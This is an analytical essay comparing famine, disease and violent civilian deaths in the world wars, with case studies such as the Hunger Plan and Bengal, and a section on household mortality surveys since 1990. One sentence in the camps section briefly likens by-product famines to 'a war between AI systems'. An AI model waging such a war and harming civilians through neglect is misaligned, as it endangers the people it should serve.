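Hunger accounts for much of the difference. Older compilations often left out famine deaths in Asia, and Ó Gráda's VoxEU column puts those in Bengal, Java, Vietnam and the Chinese province of Henan at 6.4 to 7.5 million. Ó Gráda also covers a longer period. The total for the Second World War runs to 1947, which includes a Soviet famine that killed about 900,000 people after the fighting ended. The total for the First includes hunger in Soviet Russia up to 1922. The famine of 1921–22 killed 3 to 5 million people there, and Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* notes that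 its victims are hard to separate from those of the world war and the civil war.

Reviewers have mostly praised the book. The economist Tyler Cowen called it first-rate on the blog Marginal Revolution. Laurence Marley, in The Irish Times, states only one reservation, about the short epilogue on present-day wars. Marley also points out that famine was the greatest single cause of death only if the Soviet deaths of 1918 to 1922 are counted as part of the war. Fintan Lane, in History Ireland, is more comfortable with the long timescale because deaths from famine do not stop at an armistice. Lane repeats Ó Gráda's argument that the Russian civil war can count as a continuation of the First World War.

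Marley's point matters a great deal for the First World War and much less for the Second. A drought struck the Volga region in 1921, after years of civil war and grain seizures by the Bolshevik government. Attributing the deaths that followed to the world war means arguing that the war caused the revolution, the revolution caused the civil war, and the civil war emptied the granaries. Each step is believable, but the same reasoning could extend the war's toll almost indefinitely.

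The famine figures are also rough. Lane reports that Ó Gráda's table for the Second World War adds up to between 20 and 21 million deaths. The tolls in the earlier VoxEU column add up to 16 or 17 million, even though they include about 3 million Soviet prisoners of war. In a 2024 post about the book, Ó Gráda wrote that war famines killed "over twenty million civilians" and put total civilian deaths at about sixty million. Both figures are lower than the publisher's. Marley quotes Ó Gráda's caveat that all such counts will always be "approximate at best".

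### Civilians who died by violence

If famine killed 30 million of 65 million civilians, it killed 46 percent of them. It can still be the largest single cause, because the other 35 million deaths are divided among genocide, reprisals, bombing and other causes. But the common claim about indirect deaths compares deprivation with all violence combined, and in that comparison famine is no longer the larger cause.

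The Nazis and their collaborators murdered between 5.5 and 6 million Jews, about half of the 11.4 million in Europe. They also killed very large numbers of other civilians, especially in Poland and the Soviet Union. The blog Weapons and Warfare reproduces a post-war commission's count of 7.4 million Soviet civilians deliberately killed by the occupiers. That figure presumably includes Soviet Jews as well as villagers shot in reprisals, so adding it to the Holocaust toll would count many people twice. *Europe by numbers* reports that Western scholars have accused the Soviet wartime commission on Nazi crimes both of inflating the number of victims and of arbitrarily reducing it, especially by disregarding murdered Jews. Estimates of civilian deaths in China from military action and atrocities range from 7.4 to 8.2 million.

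Bombing killed far fewer civilians. Richard Overy, a historian of the air war, puts the toll in Europe at around 600,000. Japan lost between 550,000 and 800,000 civilians to military action of every kind, including the atomic bombs. Popular figures for individual raids have often been much too high. Stephenson's (2013) review of *The Bombing War* reports that estimates for Dresden once ran up to 250,000 dead, the figure given by the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, but are now around 25,000.

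Both sides came to regard city dwellers as legitimate targets, as Ó Gráda describes in *Defeating Death Only with Death*, HNN's extract from the book. By April 1941, 55 percent of the British public approved of bombing German civilians. The bombing deaths were therefore not accidents of inaccurate weapons, although in the autumn of 1941 only about one British crew in five dropped its bombs within five miles of the target.

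Adding up such figures country by country gives about 30 million civilian deaths from military action and atrocities in the Second World War. Ó Gráda's total implies a similar number. Of the 35 million civilians who died in the two wars from causes other than famine, up to 2 million died in the genocides of the First World War era, and most of the rest must have died in the Second. The two estimates are not independent, since they draw on many of the same national figures, but both put deaths from violence well above the 20 or 21 million deaths from famine.

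The First World War was very different. Air raids killed few people, and the largest violent cause of civilian death was genocide, mainly of Armenians and Greeks in the Ottoman Empire, along with massacres of Jews in Ukraine in 1919 and 1920. Subtracting about 20.5 million famine deaths for the Second World War from Ó Gráda's total of 30 million leaves roughly 9.5 million for the First and its aftermath, or nearly five for every death by genocide. Counting civilians whom soldiers killed outside the genocides would lower this ratio, but probably not to near one.

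At least on these figures, the common claim is true of the First World War but not the Second. *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914–1945*, published by the World Peace Foundation, says that hunger killed as many people as direct violence did in each war. For civilians, this is roughly right for the two wars combined, since Ó Gráda's total splits into 30 million and 35 million, but it is hard to reconcile with the figures for either war alone.

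### Camps, marches and prisoners of war

Many victims of the worst crimes of both wars died of hunger, thirst, exhaustion or disease. The Ottoman government destroyed the Armenians largely by driving them into the desert, where they died without food or water. Many of these deaths count as direct only if the forced march itself, and not just an act such as a shooting, is treated as violence. The Ottoman government was responsible for them whichever definition is used.

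Our World in Data includes mass intentional starvation in its list of famines, and notes that some of these events are missing from other lists, perhaps because their compilers attributed the deaths to conflict. Anyone who combines famine deaths from one list with violent deaths from another can therefore count the same people twice or miss them altogether.

In the Soviet Union, the choice between counting deaths as direct or indirect affects millions of people. Weapons and Warfare reproduces a count of 7.4 million civilians deliberately killed, 2.2 million who died as forced labourers in Germany and 4.1 million who died from the harsh conditions of the occupation. The labourers are difficult to classify because they died of overwork, hunger and disease as well as violence, but were in German hands because armed men had taken them there. Moving all of them from direct to indirect would change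 the totals for the Second World War from about 30 million direct and 20.5 million indirect deaths to about 28 million direct and 23 million indirect. Another 2.5 million deaths would have to move before the two were equal. Some could come from the ghettos and concentration camps, where hunger and disease killed many of the Jews whom the usual figures count as murdered.

The Soviet prisoners of war who starved were soldiers, so their deaths cannot count towards a civilian total. According to Ó Gráda's VoxEU column, about 7 million Soviet citizens starved in occupied areas, and some 3 million of them were prisoners. The World Peace Foundation likewise treats the prisoners' deaths as a use of starvation to exterminate people. If the table in the book also includes them, only about 17.5 million of its famine deaths were civilian. There is still a case for studying the two groups together, because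 the prisoners had no more control over their food than civilians in a besieged city.

The captors chose who would starve, as the besiegers of Leningrad did. Lane reports that Ó Gráda considers some of the famines intentional and many others by-products of war, in which the people in charge disregarded the local population. Deaths in the by-product famines, the closer parallel to a war between AI systems, must total well below the 30 million.

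### Whether influenza belongs to the war

In 1918 and 1919 an influenza pandemic killed more people than the fighting did. *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City* (Faust, Lin and del Rio, 2020) gives about 50 million deaths worldwide, and Chandra gives a range of 25 to 100 million. If the war caused a substantial share of these deaths, they would far outnumber all other civilian deaths of the First World War. Without influenza, the ratio of famine deaths (9.5 million) to genocide deaths (2 million) is a little under 5. If the war caused a tenth of 50 million influenza deaths, adding them to the famine deaths raises the ratio to about 7. If it caused all of them, the ratio is about 30, or 17 to 55 using Chandra's range.

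Prost excludes civilian influenza deaths wherever medical care remained normal, on the grounds that as many people would have died without the war. Influenza also killed large numbers of people in the United States, far from the fighting. But Prost includes soldiers who died of influenza, about 32,000 of them in the French army, because life in the trenches may have weakened them.

The war may well have helped spread the virus. It packed young men into barracks, trains and troopships, and hundreds of thousands of American soldiers crossed the Atlantic in 1918. More than 38,000 American soldiers died of illness before leaving the United States, many of them from influenza. Prost leaves them out because they were not malnourished and never reached the war. This seems too strict, since most of them would not have been living in crowded camps without the war. *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph,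 Missouri 1910-1923*, a study of death certificates from one American town, found a mild wave between February and May 1918, before the severe one that began in October. The virus was therefore circulating in the American Midwest early in the year, but this does not show how much troop movements helped it spread.

The evidence that the war made influenza deadlier is weaker. The Saint Joseph study reports excess mortality of 4.39 percent of the population in India, 0.39 percent in the United States and 0.2 percent in neutral Denmark. Chandra's figure for Japan is about 3.7 percent, though Japan lost at most about a thousand soldiers in the war. In the unoccupied part of France, civilian deaths rose from 583,000 in 1917 to 722,000 in 1918 and were still 617,000 in 1919. That is 173,000 more deaths than if both years had matched 1917, or roughly half a percent of the people there. France had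 the Western Front on its soil, yet excess mortality among its civilians was only slightly higher than in the United States and far lower than in Japan. Poverty and region seem to have mattered much more than distance from the fighting.

Russia, the Balkans and the Ottoman Empire may be exceptions, because food supplies and medical care had broken down there, and Prost accepts that bad nutrition in those countries often made sickness fatal. It is reasonable to attribute some influenza deaths to the war, but attributing nearly all of them would be very hard to defend. Nobody has a good method for choosing the share, and a tenth is only an illustration.

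### Ratios for each war

The table below combines these choices. The narrow definition counts deaths from hunger and disease among civilians at home or in flight as indirect. It treats deportation and captivity as violence, so deaths on marches and in camps are direct. It leaves out the famines of 1921–22 and 1946–47, about 100,000 famine deaths in Tokyo in late 1945, and the Soviet prisoners of war.

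The wide definition includes all of those famines. It also counts the deaths of the 2.2 million forced labourers, and of half the victims of genocide in the First World War, as indirect rather than direct. The half is a guess, since no reliable count separates Armenians who were shot from those who died of thirst. The wide figures also include the prisoners of war, who were not civilians, to show how far including them could raise the ratio.

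The figures for the First World War are less reliable than those for the Second. They leave out civilians killed by soldiers outside the genocides, which makes the ratios too high, and the famine figure comes from subtracting one rough total from another. The largest uncertainties for the Second World War are in the Chinese and Soviet death tolls.

| War and definition | Direct deaths (millions) | Indirect deaths (millions) | Indirect-to-direct ratio |
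|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, narrow | 2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| First World War, wide | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| First World War, wide, with a tenth of influenza deaths | 1 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| First World War, wide, with all influenza deaths | 1 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Second World War, narrow | 30 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Second World War, wide | 28 | 23 | 0.8 |

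## Famine histories: who starved in the world wars, and why

The famine totals for the two world wars include both people whom a government meant to starve and people whom no government was thinking about. Historians can often distinguish the two groups in individual famines because officials left minutes, cables and diaries.

### Starving the enemy

Britain and its allies blockaded Germany from 1914 until July 1919, eight months after the armistice, partly to put pressure on it through civilian hunger. In December 1918 the German health office attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the blockade. By 1928 German researchers had lowered the figure to about 424,000. The higher number appeared just before the peace negotiations, when Germany had good reason to stress its suffering. Both figures are estimates based on comparing wartime with peacetime deaths, not counts of people who starved. Germans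 also went hungry because the army had taken men and horses from the farms, and because explosives factories used nitrogen that would otherwise have gone into fertiliser. Even an exact figure for excess deaths would therefore not show how many the blockade caused.

The World Peace Foundation thinks hunger arguably decided the First World War, because Britain and its allies starved Germany and Austria-Hungary before German submarines could starve Britain. According to *Dying Hungry* (Feferman, 2021), the Nazis believed that food shortages had broken the German home front, blamed the Jews for the shortages, and resolved that other peoples would go hungry in the next war instead.

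Herbert Backe, the state secretary in the German food ministry, devised what historians call the Hunger Plan for taking food from the Soviet Union. He regarded Ukraine as a territory with surplus food and classed large parts of Russia as "deficit territories", where people ate more than they grew. Germany could take the surplus for itself by cutting off supplies to the deficit territories, and the people there who had depended on that food would starve. Ó Gráda's VoxEU column describes it as a plan to expel and starve 30 million people.

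The best-known evidence is a one-page record of a meeting in Berlin on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. An English translation is Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941). The officials noted that the whole German army would have to eat Russian food in the third year of the war, and that "many millions of people will be starved to death" if Germany took what it needed. Arnold and Lübbers (2007) translate the German phrase, *zig Millionen*, more closely as "tens of millions" in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*.

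Historians disagree about what this page proves. Alex Kay argues that leading officials approved mass murder that day, and compares the meeting with the Wannsee conference of January 1942 on the murder of the Jews. Arnold and Lübbers reply that the page records only what Backe demanded, not what the others decided, that nobody knows how many people attended, and that Hitler never signed the directive under discussion. They accept that Backe drew up the plan on Hitler's instructions and that Hitler considered millions of deaths acceptable in order to get the food. Their objection therefore concerns the army's guilt more than whether Germany's leaders foresaw the starvation.

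Other evidence proves a wish to be rid of the people, which neither the record of 2 May nor the German order about Soviet cities proves by itself. In December 1941 P. H. Seraphim, a logistics expert in Ukraine, proposed "eradicating surplus mouths", meaning Jews and the inhabitants of large cities such as Kyiv. *Famine As an Instrument of Nazi Occupation Policy in Ukraine, 1941-44*, by the Ukrainian historians Lysenko, Zabolotna and Maievs'kyi, describes a plan to clear the land of its "superfluous" population for German settlers.

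Germany never carried out the plan in full. Ó Gráda's column attributes about 4 million civilian deaths to brutal requisitioning in the occupied Soviet territories, whereas The New York Review of Books attributes the same number to a policy of killing by hunger. The rations support the harsher description. From November 1941, the maximum ration in towns was about 1,200 calories a day for people doing work useful to the Germans, 850 for other adults, and 420 for Jews and children under 14. Feferman puts the calories needed for survival at 2,400. The authorities issued these rations only if they judged that residents had used up their own stocks and that deliveries to Germany would not suffer. In the Crimea, General Erich von Manstein wrote that much of the population of enemy towns would have to starve.

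Germany's own food supply gained less than these deaths might suggest. Gerhard (2009), in *Food and Genocide*, cites an estimate that imports provided 9.8 percent of Germany's food in the last year before the war and 14.8 percent in 1942–43. The figures are rough and leave out the food that German soldiers ate in the east, which was much of the food Germany took.

The German siege of Leningrad killed between 700,000 and 800,000 civilians by January 1944, according to The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad*, though some popular accounts say more than a million. The New York Review of Books (2018) puts the toll at around 800,000, or 40 percent of the pre-war population. That percentage looks too high for a city of about 3 million, and a quarter to a third is more plausible. Most of the dead starved, but nobody can separate them statistically from those who died of disease or shelling. Later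 winters were less deadly because fewer people were left to feed and boats and trucks brought food across Lake Ladoga, whose far shore the Red Army still held. Soviet officials also prevented major epidemics in the city, which many better-supplied places failed to do.

### How Bengal starved

About 2.1 million people in Bengal, a province of British India, died in the famine of 1943–44, or 3 percent of its population. Japan occasionally bombed Bengal's cities but never invaded. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, still calls the Bengal famine a war famine, and traces how a series of wartime decisions turned a poor harvest into a disaster.

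Bengal had little food to spare even in good years. A normal crop of about 9 million tons of rice gave an adult man roughly a pound a day, or less than 2,000 calories. In March 1942 Japanese forces took Rangoon, and Bengal lost its imports of Burmese rice, which were only a small part of what it ate. Fearing an invasion, British officials then removed rice from coastal districts they thought had a surplus. They also seized and destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, so that Japanese soldiers could not use them. Fishermen and boatmen lost their living, and moving rice became more expensive in a province that depended on its rivers.

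On 16 October 1942 a cyclone struck Midnapur, a coastal district of Bengal, as the autumn rice was flowering. A fungus then attacked the damaged plants. News of the cyclone took nearly a fortnight to reach a senior minister in Bengal's government, and officials suppressed the details until January because the information might have helped the Japanese. In February 1943 the agriculture minister put the year's rice production at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million.

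Prices had already begun to climb. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost 10 rupees in November 1942 and twice that five months later. By the autumn of 1943, the black-market price was 40 rupees in the city and up to 80 in parts of the east. The government also gave Calcutta priority over other areas when it allocated supplies. The city made more than half of India's war goods, with a workforce of up to a million, and in December 1942 officials forcibly requisitioned rice from mills and warehouses in the area to feed these workers.

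Bengal received little rice from the rest of India. A plan drawn up in Delhi allotted it 370,000 tons for a year, about 4 percent of its needs, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. Neighbouring Bihar banned food exports without a permit. In June 1943 rice cost about 30 rupees a maund in one Bengali market and about 6 in the province of Sind, on the other side of India. In peacetime, traders would have had a strong incentive to ship rice from Sind to Bengal.

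Bengal's remaining option was help from overseas. In July 1943 the British war cabinet, which still blamed hoarding for the shortage, offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, with the wheat to wait in Ceylon for instructions. The lowest estimate Ó Gráda quotes put Bengal's shortfall at a million tons. In September the cabinet decided that it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that, for the war effort, the starvation of Bengalis was "less serious than sturdy Greeks".

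The Bengal government could not apply the Famine Codes, British India's standing rules for relief, because it did not have enough food for the rations they prescribed. The minister for food supplies, H. S. Suhrawardy, had an expert devise a gruel containing as little rice as possible. Aid increased after the army took over its funding in October 1943, and a very large harvest followed in December, according to doc.surf's *Bengal famine of 1943*. But more than half the deaths came in 1944, from disease, after the food crisis had eased. Starving people had crowded into towns and queued for hours outside food shops, and cholera had broken out in Calcutta as early as May 1943. Ó Gráda notes that in the war's famines, most victims in Europe and Japan died of starvation itself, while most elsewhere died of infectious disease.

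### Whether Bengal was short of food

The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had enough rice to feed everybody. According to a critic's summary, *Professor Sen's version*, he calculated that Bengal had at least 11 percent more food available in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his theory, whether people starve depends on their entitlement to food, meaning what they can grow, buy or claim. A farm labourer whose wage stays the same while the price of rice doubles can buy only half as much, even if the harvest is no smaller. The poorest could not compete with groups who ate more because the war had raised their incomes, or with speculators who held rice back in the hope of higher prices.

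British officials had also blamed hoarding, and in 1943 they tested the idea by searching for hidden rice. The government sent officials and some 30,000 temporary workers through the countryside in June, and 2,850 officers searched 250,000 premises in and around Calcutta in August. The rural search located about 300,000 tons, which the Bengal government described as ordinary stocks with hardly any surplus, and the Calcutta search found almost no hoards. The authorities easily caught people who hoarded or overcharged for other goods. Of 622 prosecutions in July, 130 concerned flour, 115 sugar and only 43 rice.

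Ó Gráda regards this as strong evidence that food was short, and adds that prices would have fallen further in early 1944 if traders had been holding large stocks. The searches are the better argument, because officials had staked their reputations on finding the rice. Ó Gráda also argues from the huge scale on which desperate families sold or mortgaged land in 1943, but this does not help decide between the theories, because people who cannot afford rice sell their land whether or not the province has enough rice.

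The size of the shortage remains uncertain. Bengal lacked about a quarter of the food it needed according to the agriculture minister's figures, or about a tenth according to a leading merchant's estimate of a million-ton shortage. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal could have coped with the smaller shortage in peacetime.

Sen's approach still explains where people died, which a simple shortage does not. The harvest failed worst in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, the local fall in farm output did not help predict how many people died. Eastern districts normally bought rice from elsewhere, and once trade broke down they could not get it at a price poor people could afford. So the province had too little rice, and the war also determined who went without. On either account, the deaths were a by-product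 of the war. The cabinet used the ships for other purposes, but nobody in London or Delhi wanted Bengalis to starve.

### Occupied and neutral countries

Ó Gráda estimates that famine killed about 300,000 people in Greece, or 5 percent of its population. De Zwarte and del Arco Blanco, in *The Allied blockade and British politics of food and famine*, give about 400,000. Greece depended on imported food. Germany, Italy and Bulgaria occupied it in the spring of 1941, divided it into zones, and restricted shipping, fishing and travel between them. The occupying troops quickly took the cattle around Athens, according to an extract from Ó Gráda's book posted on Marginal Revolution. The British navy then blocked food shipments because Britain treated them as contraband that might feed the Germans.

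Neither side had set out to kill Greeks, and Greece was Britain's ally. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, admitted in the winter of 1941–42 that British policy was "partially responsible for starving the most gallant of our Allies". Churchill had announced in August 1940 that only German looting or bad distribution could cause famine in Europe. The occupiers could equally blame the blockade. When both sides in a war contribute to a shortage, each can hold the other responsible for ending it.

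The largest famines outside Europe, apart from Bengal, were in places under Japanese occupation or attack. In the Chinese province of Henan, drought and war killed about 2 million people in 1942–43, roughly 5 percent of the population, and drove another 2 to 3 million from their homes. The World Peace Foundation notes that both armies in China used scorched-earth tactics, destroying whatever the enemy might eat. On Java, famine killed 3 to 6 percent of the population in 1943–45. The Japanese army relied on local food there, as it did throughout the war, and its soldiers often went hungry.

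Vietnam lost about a million people in 1944–45, again around 5 percent of the population. It was a French colony under Japanese occupation, and American aircraft were bombing its transport. Huff (2019), in *Causes and consequences of the Great Vietnam Famine, 1944–5*, argues that typhoons on the coast caused a food shortage and that the Japanese, the French or the Americans could each have limited the famine but, under the pressure of war, did not. The historian Geoffrey Gunn, quoted by Mandala Projects, thinks instead that the country had no absolute shortage and that distribution failed, because surplus rice from the Mekong delta in the south did not reach the north. The two explanations differ largely in scale. The north can have too little rice while the country as a whole has enough, and a bombed railway turns the northern shortage into a famine. In *The Great Vietnamese Famine of 1944-45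 Revisited*, Gunn declines to sort the blame into deliberate policy, neglect and unforeseen consequences, which a court would have to do.

Colonial subjects are hard to place between belligerents and bystanders. Bengalis belonged to an empire at war and some worked in its factories, but they had not chosen the war, and many Hindu politicians did not support it. People in neutral countries were closer to being bystanders. Persia declared itself neutral in 1914, but Ottoman, Russian and British forces fought on its soil and took or bought up its food, and a drought made the shortages worse. Estimates of the famine deaths between 1917 and 1919 range from 2 million or fewer to the 8 to 10 million proposed by the historian Mohammad Gholi Majd. Majd's figure requires a pre-war population of nearly 20 million, but most historians put it at 10 or 11 million. If they are right, a loss on Majd's scale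 would have killed most of the country's people. In the Second World War, British and Soviet troops occupied the country, by then called Iran, and their harsh requisitioning of food led to hunger and disease, though Ó Gráda thinks the death toll was probably modest.

Spain was also officially neutral, though General Franco supplied Germany and refuelled its submarines. About 200,000 Spaniards died of starvation and related disease in the three years after their civil war ended in 1939. De Zwarte and del Arco Blanco attribute the famine mainly to Franco's attempt to make the economy self-sufficient, but show that Britain made it worse. The British navy controlled which cargoes reached Spain, and the British government relaxed or tightened the supply of wheat and oil according to how friendly Franco was to Hitler. Churchill called the blockade "a very powerful lever" for keeping Spain out of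 the war. The British knew what hunger could achieve and used it, so they were not acting out of indifference. They wanted to change Franco's behaviour, but the people who went hungry were ordinary Spaniards.

### Who was spared

Britain, Germany and Japan all avoided famine at home during the Second World War. Food imports into Britain fell from 22 million tons a year to about 11 million, but Britain and Germany both kept average consumption at about 3,000 calories a day. They rationed food and gave more of it to soldiers and people doing heavy work. People in Japan consumed much less, about 2,000 calories a day before Pearl Harbor, 1,900 in 1944 and 1,680 by the end of the war. Rice ran short and the fish ration halved, so more people fell ill with tuberculosis and with beriberi, a disease caused by vitamin deficiency. Famine came to Tokyo after the surrender, but Ó Gráda finds no excess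 mortality from hunger in Japan during the war.

Rationing alone did not save these countries. France rationed food too, but official rations provided only about 1,180 calories a day, and deaths rose in some areas. Effective rationing needed a government that had food to distribute, could control the supply, and wanted its civilians fit to work. Germany met all these conditions, partly by taking food from elsewhere. The Soviet Union had been invaded and was much poorer, but it fed most people in its unoccupied territory with good harvests, a huge increase in potato growing, and food from its allies.

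Being needed by a government therefore helped people a great deal. In Bengal it protected Calcutta's war workers, but left everyone else somewhat worse off. In occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, workers received larger rations, but often not enough to live on. Jews in the Polish ghettos who had jobs received about 1,220 calories a day, while refugees from other towns received 807. German officials disagreed over whether to exploit Jewish workers or starve them, and in the end they killed most of them. Backe had planned to starve millions of Soviet citizens, but he came to value them as workers as Germany's need for labour grew, and in April 1942 he argued that Russian labourers needed normal rations to work.

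Political need could also protect people who did no useful work. Feferman finds no record of starvation among Jews inside Germany, although the authorities gave them smaller rations and restricted their shopping hours. Food was more plentiful there than in Poland, and the regime did not want to upset their German neighbours. Sen argues more broadly that in democracies, a free press and the risk of losing an election push leaders to prevent famine. Research on independent India supports this argument, finding that states with more newspaper readers and more accountable politicians gave more generous relief. Neither check worked properly in wartime Bengal, because censorship kept much of the British public from learning about the famine until autumn 1943 and Bengalis had no vote in British elections.

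People whose government could not or would not feed them depended on outsiders. In the First World War, both sides allowed Herbert Hoover's relief commission to supply food to 7.3 million people in German-occupied Belgium and 2 million in northern France. British officials later concluded that this had prolonged German resistance and that relief was almost impossible to stop once it had begun. They therefore refused nearly every request for relief in the Second World War.

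Britain made an exception to its blockade for Greece, for reasons that were only partly humanitarian. British ministers feared that Greeks would blame them for the famine, and they wanted a friendly Greece in the eastern Mediterranean after the war. Turkish ships brought some food from October 1941, but Turkey could not spare wheat. In January 1942 the war cabinet approved a single cargo of 8,000 tons. It then offered regular shipments on conditions that ministers expected Germany to reject. Neutral Swedish ships would carry the food, the belligerents would promise not to attack them, and neutral officials would supervise its distribution. Germany accepted, and the scheme began in August 1942, or in November by Ó Gráda's account. The plan was to deliver 15,000 tons of Canadian wheat a month.

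Kazamias, in *Turks, Swedes and Famished Greeks*, credits the Swedish operation with saving thousands of lives, but it came too late for many others. In Athens and its port, Piraeus, deaths had peaked at six times the normal level a few months into the occupation. They began to fall after the first Red Cross food arrived in April 1942, according to *Some Effects of Famine on the Population of Greece*, though the end of winter may also have helped. For a population of about 6 million, 15,000 tons of wheat a month comes to only 80 grams a day each. That is too little to live on, but it can keep someone alive who already has almost enough food.

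The winter famine of 1944–45 killed between 15,000 and 25,000 people in the western Netherlands, which the front line had cut off from its coal and much of its food. After Dutch railway workers went on strike in support of the Allies, the Germans also stopped food shipments for a time, so the famine was partly a punishment. Sweden offered help in early October 1944, but Britain, the United States and Germany then argued about routes and supervision, and the first Red Cross ships did not arrive until February 1945. These ships and the airdrops in the last days of the war together provided less than 8 kilograms of food per person. The Channel Islands, also under German occupation, received 70 kilograms per person from neutral sources.

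In the Greek and Dutch famines, countries outside the fighting had food to offer, and people died while belligerents decided whether to let it through. In Bengal, relief was delayed because the British government had assigned ships to the war effort. After the war, Stalin closed off outside help by concealing how badly the Soviet harvest had failed. In each case, someone could have chosen differently, but none of these choices required wanting the victims to die.

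The table lists the main cases. By its figures, deliberate starvation killed nearly 5 million civilians in the occupied Soviet Union and Leningrad during the Second World War, and unplanned famines from Greece to Java killed another 7 to 8 million. Of the victims listed, only the Persians and Spaniards were citizens of neutral countries.

| Famine | Intention | Victims' place in the war | Main cause | Deaths (share of population) |
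|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914–19 | Deliberate pressure | Civilians of a belligerent | Allied blockade and falling farm output | 424,000–763,000 (about 1%) |
| Persia, 1917–19 | By-product | People of a neutral country | Drought and foreign armies | Up to 2 million on most estimates; 8–10 million on Majd's |
| Occupied Soviet Union, 1941–44 | Deliberate | Enemy civilians under occupation | German seizure of food | About 4 million, without prisoners of war |
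| Leningrad, 1941–44 | Deliberate | Enemy civilians under siege | German siege | 700,000–800,000 (a quarter to a third) |
| Netherlands, 1944–45 | Partly punitive | Civilians under occupation | Front line, transport embargo and fuel shortage | 15,000–25,000 (under 1%) |
| Greece, 1941–44 | By-product | Civilians of an occupied ally of Britain | Occupation and Allied blockade | 300,000–400,000 (5–7%) |
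| Spain, 1939–42 | By-product, which Britain used as a lever | People of a neutral country | Franco's economic policy, then trade controls | About 200,000 (under 1%) |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | By-product | Colonial subjects of a belligerent | Poor harvest and wartime priorities | About 2.1 million (3%) |
| Henan, 1942–43 | By-product | Civilians of a belligerent | Drought and war | About 2 million (5%) |
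| Vietnam, 1944–45 | By-product | Colonial subjects under occupation | Typhoons and broken transport | About 1 million (5%) |
| Java, 1943–45 | By-product | Colonial subjects under occupation | Japanese occupation | 1.3–2.4 million (3–6%) |

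## Household surveys and comparisons between countries since 1990

Most wars since 1990 have taken place inside poor countries, where many deaths go unregistered even in peacetime. Researchers in places such as Congo and Darfur have therefore gone door to door and asked families which of their members had died. These surveys are the main evidence that modern war kills mostly by indirect means. People also use the surveys' ratios of indirect to direct deaths to estimate the toll of a new war before anyone has counted its dead.

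### Where nine to one and four to one come from

For at least a decade, writers on war and health quoted a ratio of nine indirect deaths to every direct one. Murray, King and colleagues (2002), in *Armed conflict as a public health problem*, traced the figure to its original citation and found that the source reported no empirical basis for it. The one statistical comparison they could cite suggested a much lower ratio, closer to one to one, though it compared the effects of different wars. It found that the lingering effects of the wars of 1991–97 caused the loss of about as many years of healthy life to death and disability in 1999 as the direct effects of that year's wars. Murray and colleagues thought the evidence too weak to include indirect deaths in their own global estimate.

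The ratio now in general use is four indirect deaths for every direct death. It comes from *The Many Victims of War*, a chapter in Small Arms Survey's *Global Burden of Armed Violence*, the 2008 report of a diplomatic initiative called the Geneva Declaration. The chapter found 3 to 15 indirect deaths per direct death in most conflicts since the early 1990s with good data, and proposed four as a reasonable average. It listed 13 conflicts, a few of which began long before the 1990s.

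| Conflict | Indirect-to-direct ratio | Direct and indirect deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 | 462,000 | 1,101 |
| Congo, 1998–2002 | 9.0 | 3,300,000 | 1,316 |
| South Sudan, 1999–2005 | 9.0 | 427,000 | 1,178 |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 8.1 | 1,500,000 | 676 |
| Liberia, 1989–96 | 6.1 | 175,000 | 889 |
| Northern Uganda, 2005 | 5.6 | 26,000 | 476 |
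| Congo-Brazzaville (Pool region), 2003 | 4.8 | not given | not given |
| East Timor, 1974–99 | 4.6 | 103,000 | 638 |
| Burundi, 1993–2003 | 3.5 | 300,000 | 500 |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.3 | 144,500 | 784 |
| Iraq, 2003–07 | 3.0 | 347,000 | 246 |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | 2.3 | 142,000 | 730 |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0 | 12,000 | 334 |

The median of these ratios is 4.8 and the mean is 5.8. For its global estimate, the chapter used four, a deliberately cautious round number. It multiplied about 52,000 reported direct deaths a year by four to get "at least 200,000" indirect deaths a year.

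Some of the 13 figures are much weaker than the label "good data" suggests. Sierra Leone sets the top of the range, but nobody surveyed its deaths for this purpose. The chapter projected the country's 1990 population forward at 1.96 percent a year, corrected for migration, and treated the 462,000 people missing in 2002 as the war dead. Like Franz's figure for Germany, this is an estimate of population loss. If the projection used growth of only 1.4 percent a year, the lowest rate ever measured there, about a quarter of the deaths would be direct, and the ratio of indirect to direct deaths would fall from nearly 16 to 3. The chapter considers such a low rate unrealistic.

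The entry of 9.0 for South Sudan means only that more than 90 percent of deaths were indirect. The chapter's count of violent deaths, taken from published documents, was 1,381 in seven years, which would make the ratio of indirect to violent deaths about 300. The estimate of excess deaths is just as uncertain. For two of the three regions, it is based on an assumed wartime death rate of 0.58 per 10,000 people a day and an assumed baseline of 0.5. That difference of 0.08 accounts for about 88,000 deaths. In the third region, Upper Nile, some surveys found death rates high enough to imply mass starvation, which nobody had reported at the time.

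### How a household survey works

The best-known surveys are five that the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a relief agency, carried out in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2000 and 2007. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, describes the last one, which covered more of the country than the earlier four. Since nobody had a list of Congolese households, the team drew its sample in stages. It divided the country along the front line of 2001 and chose 35 health zones, most of them at random, with larger zones more likely to be chosen. It then picked 20 villages or streets in each zone and 20 households in each village or street.

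Interviewers asked who had slept in the house the night before, and who had been born or had died there since January 2006, a period of 16 months. They recorded about 2,900 deaths, in households with 85,465 living members. The death rate follows from a simple formula, in which the half-counts estimate the number of people alive at the midpoint of the period:

deaths per 1,000 people a month = deaths ÷ (people alive + ½ deaths − ½ births) × 1,000 ÷ 16

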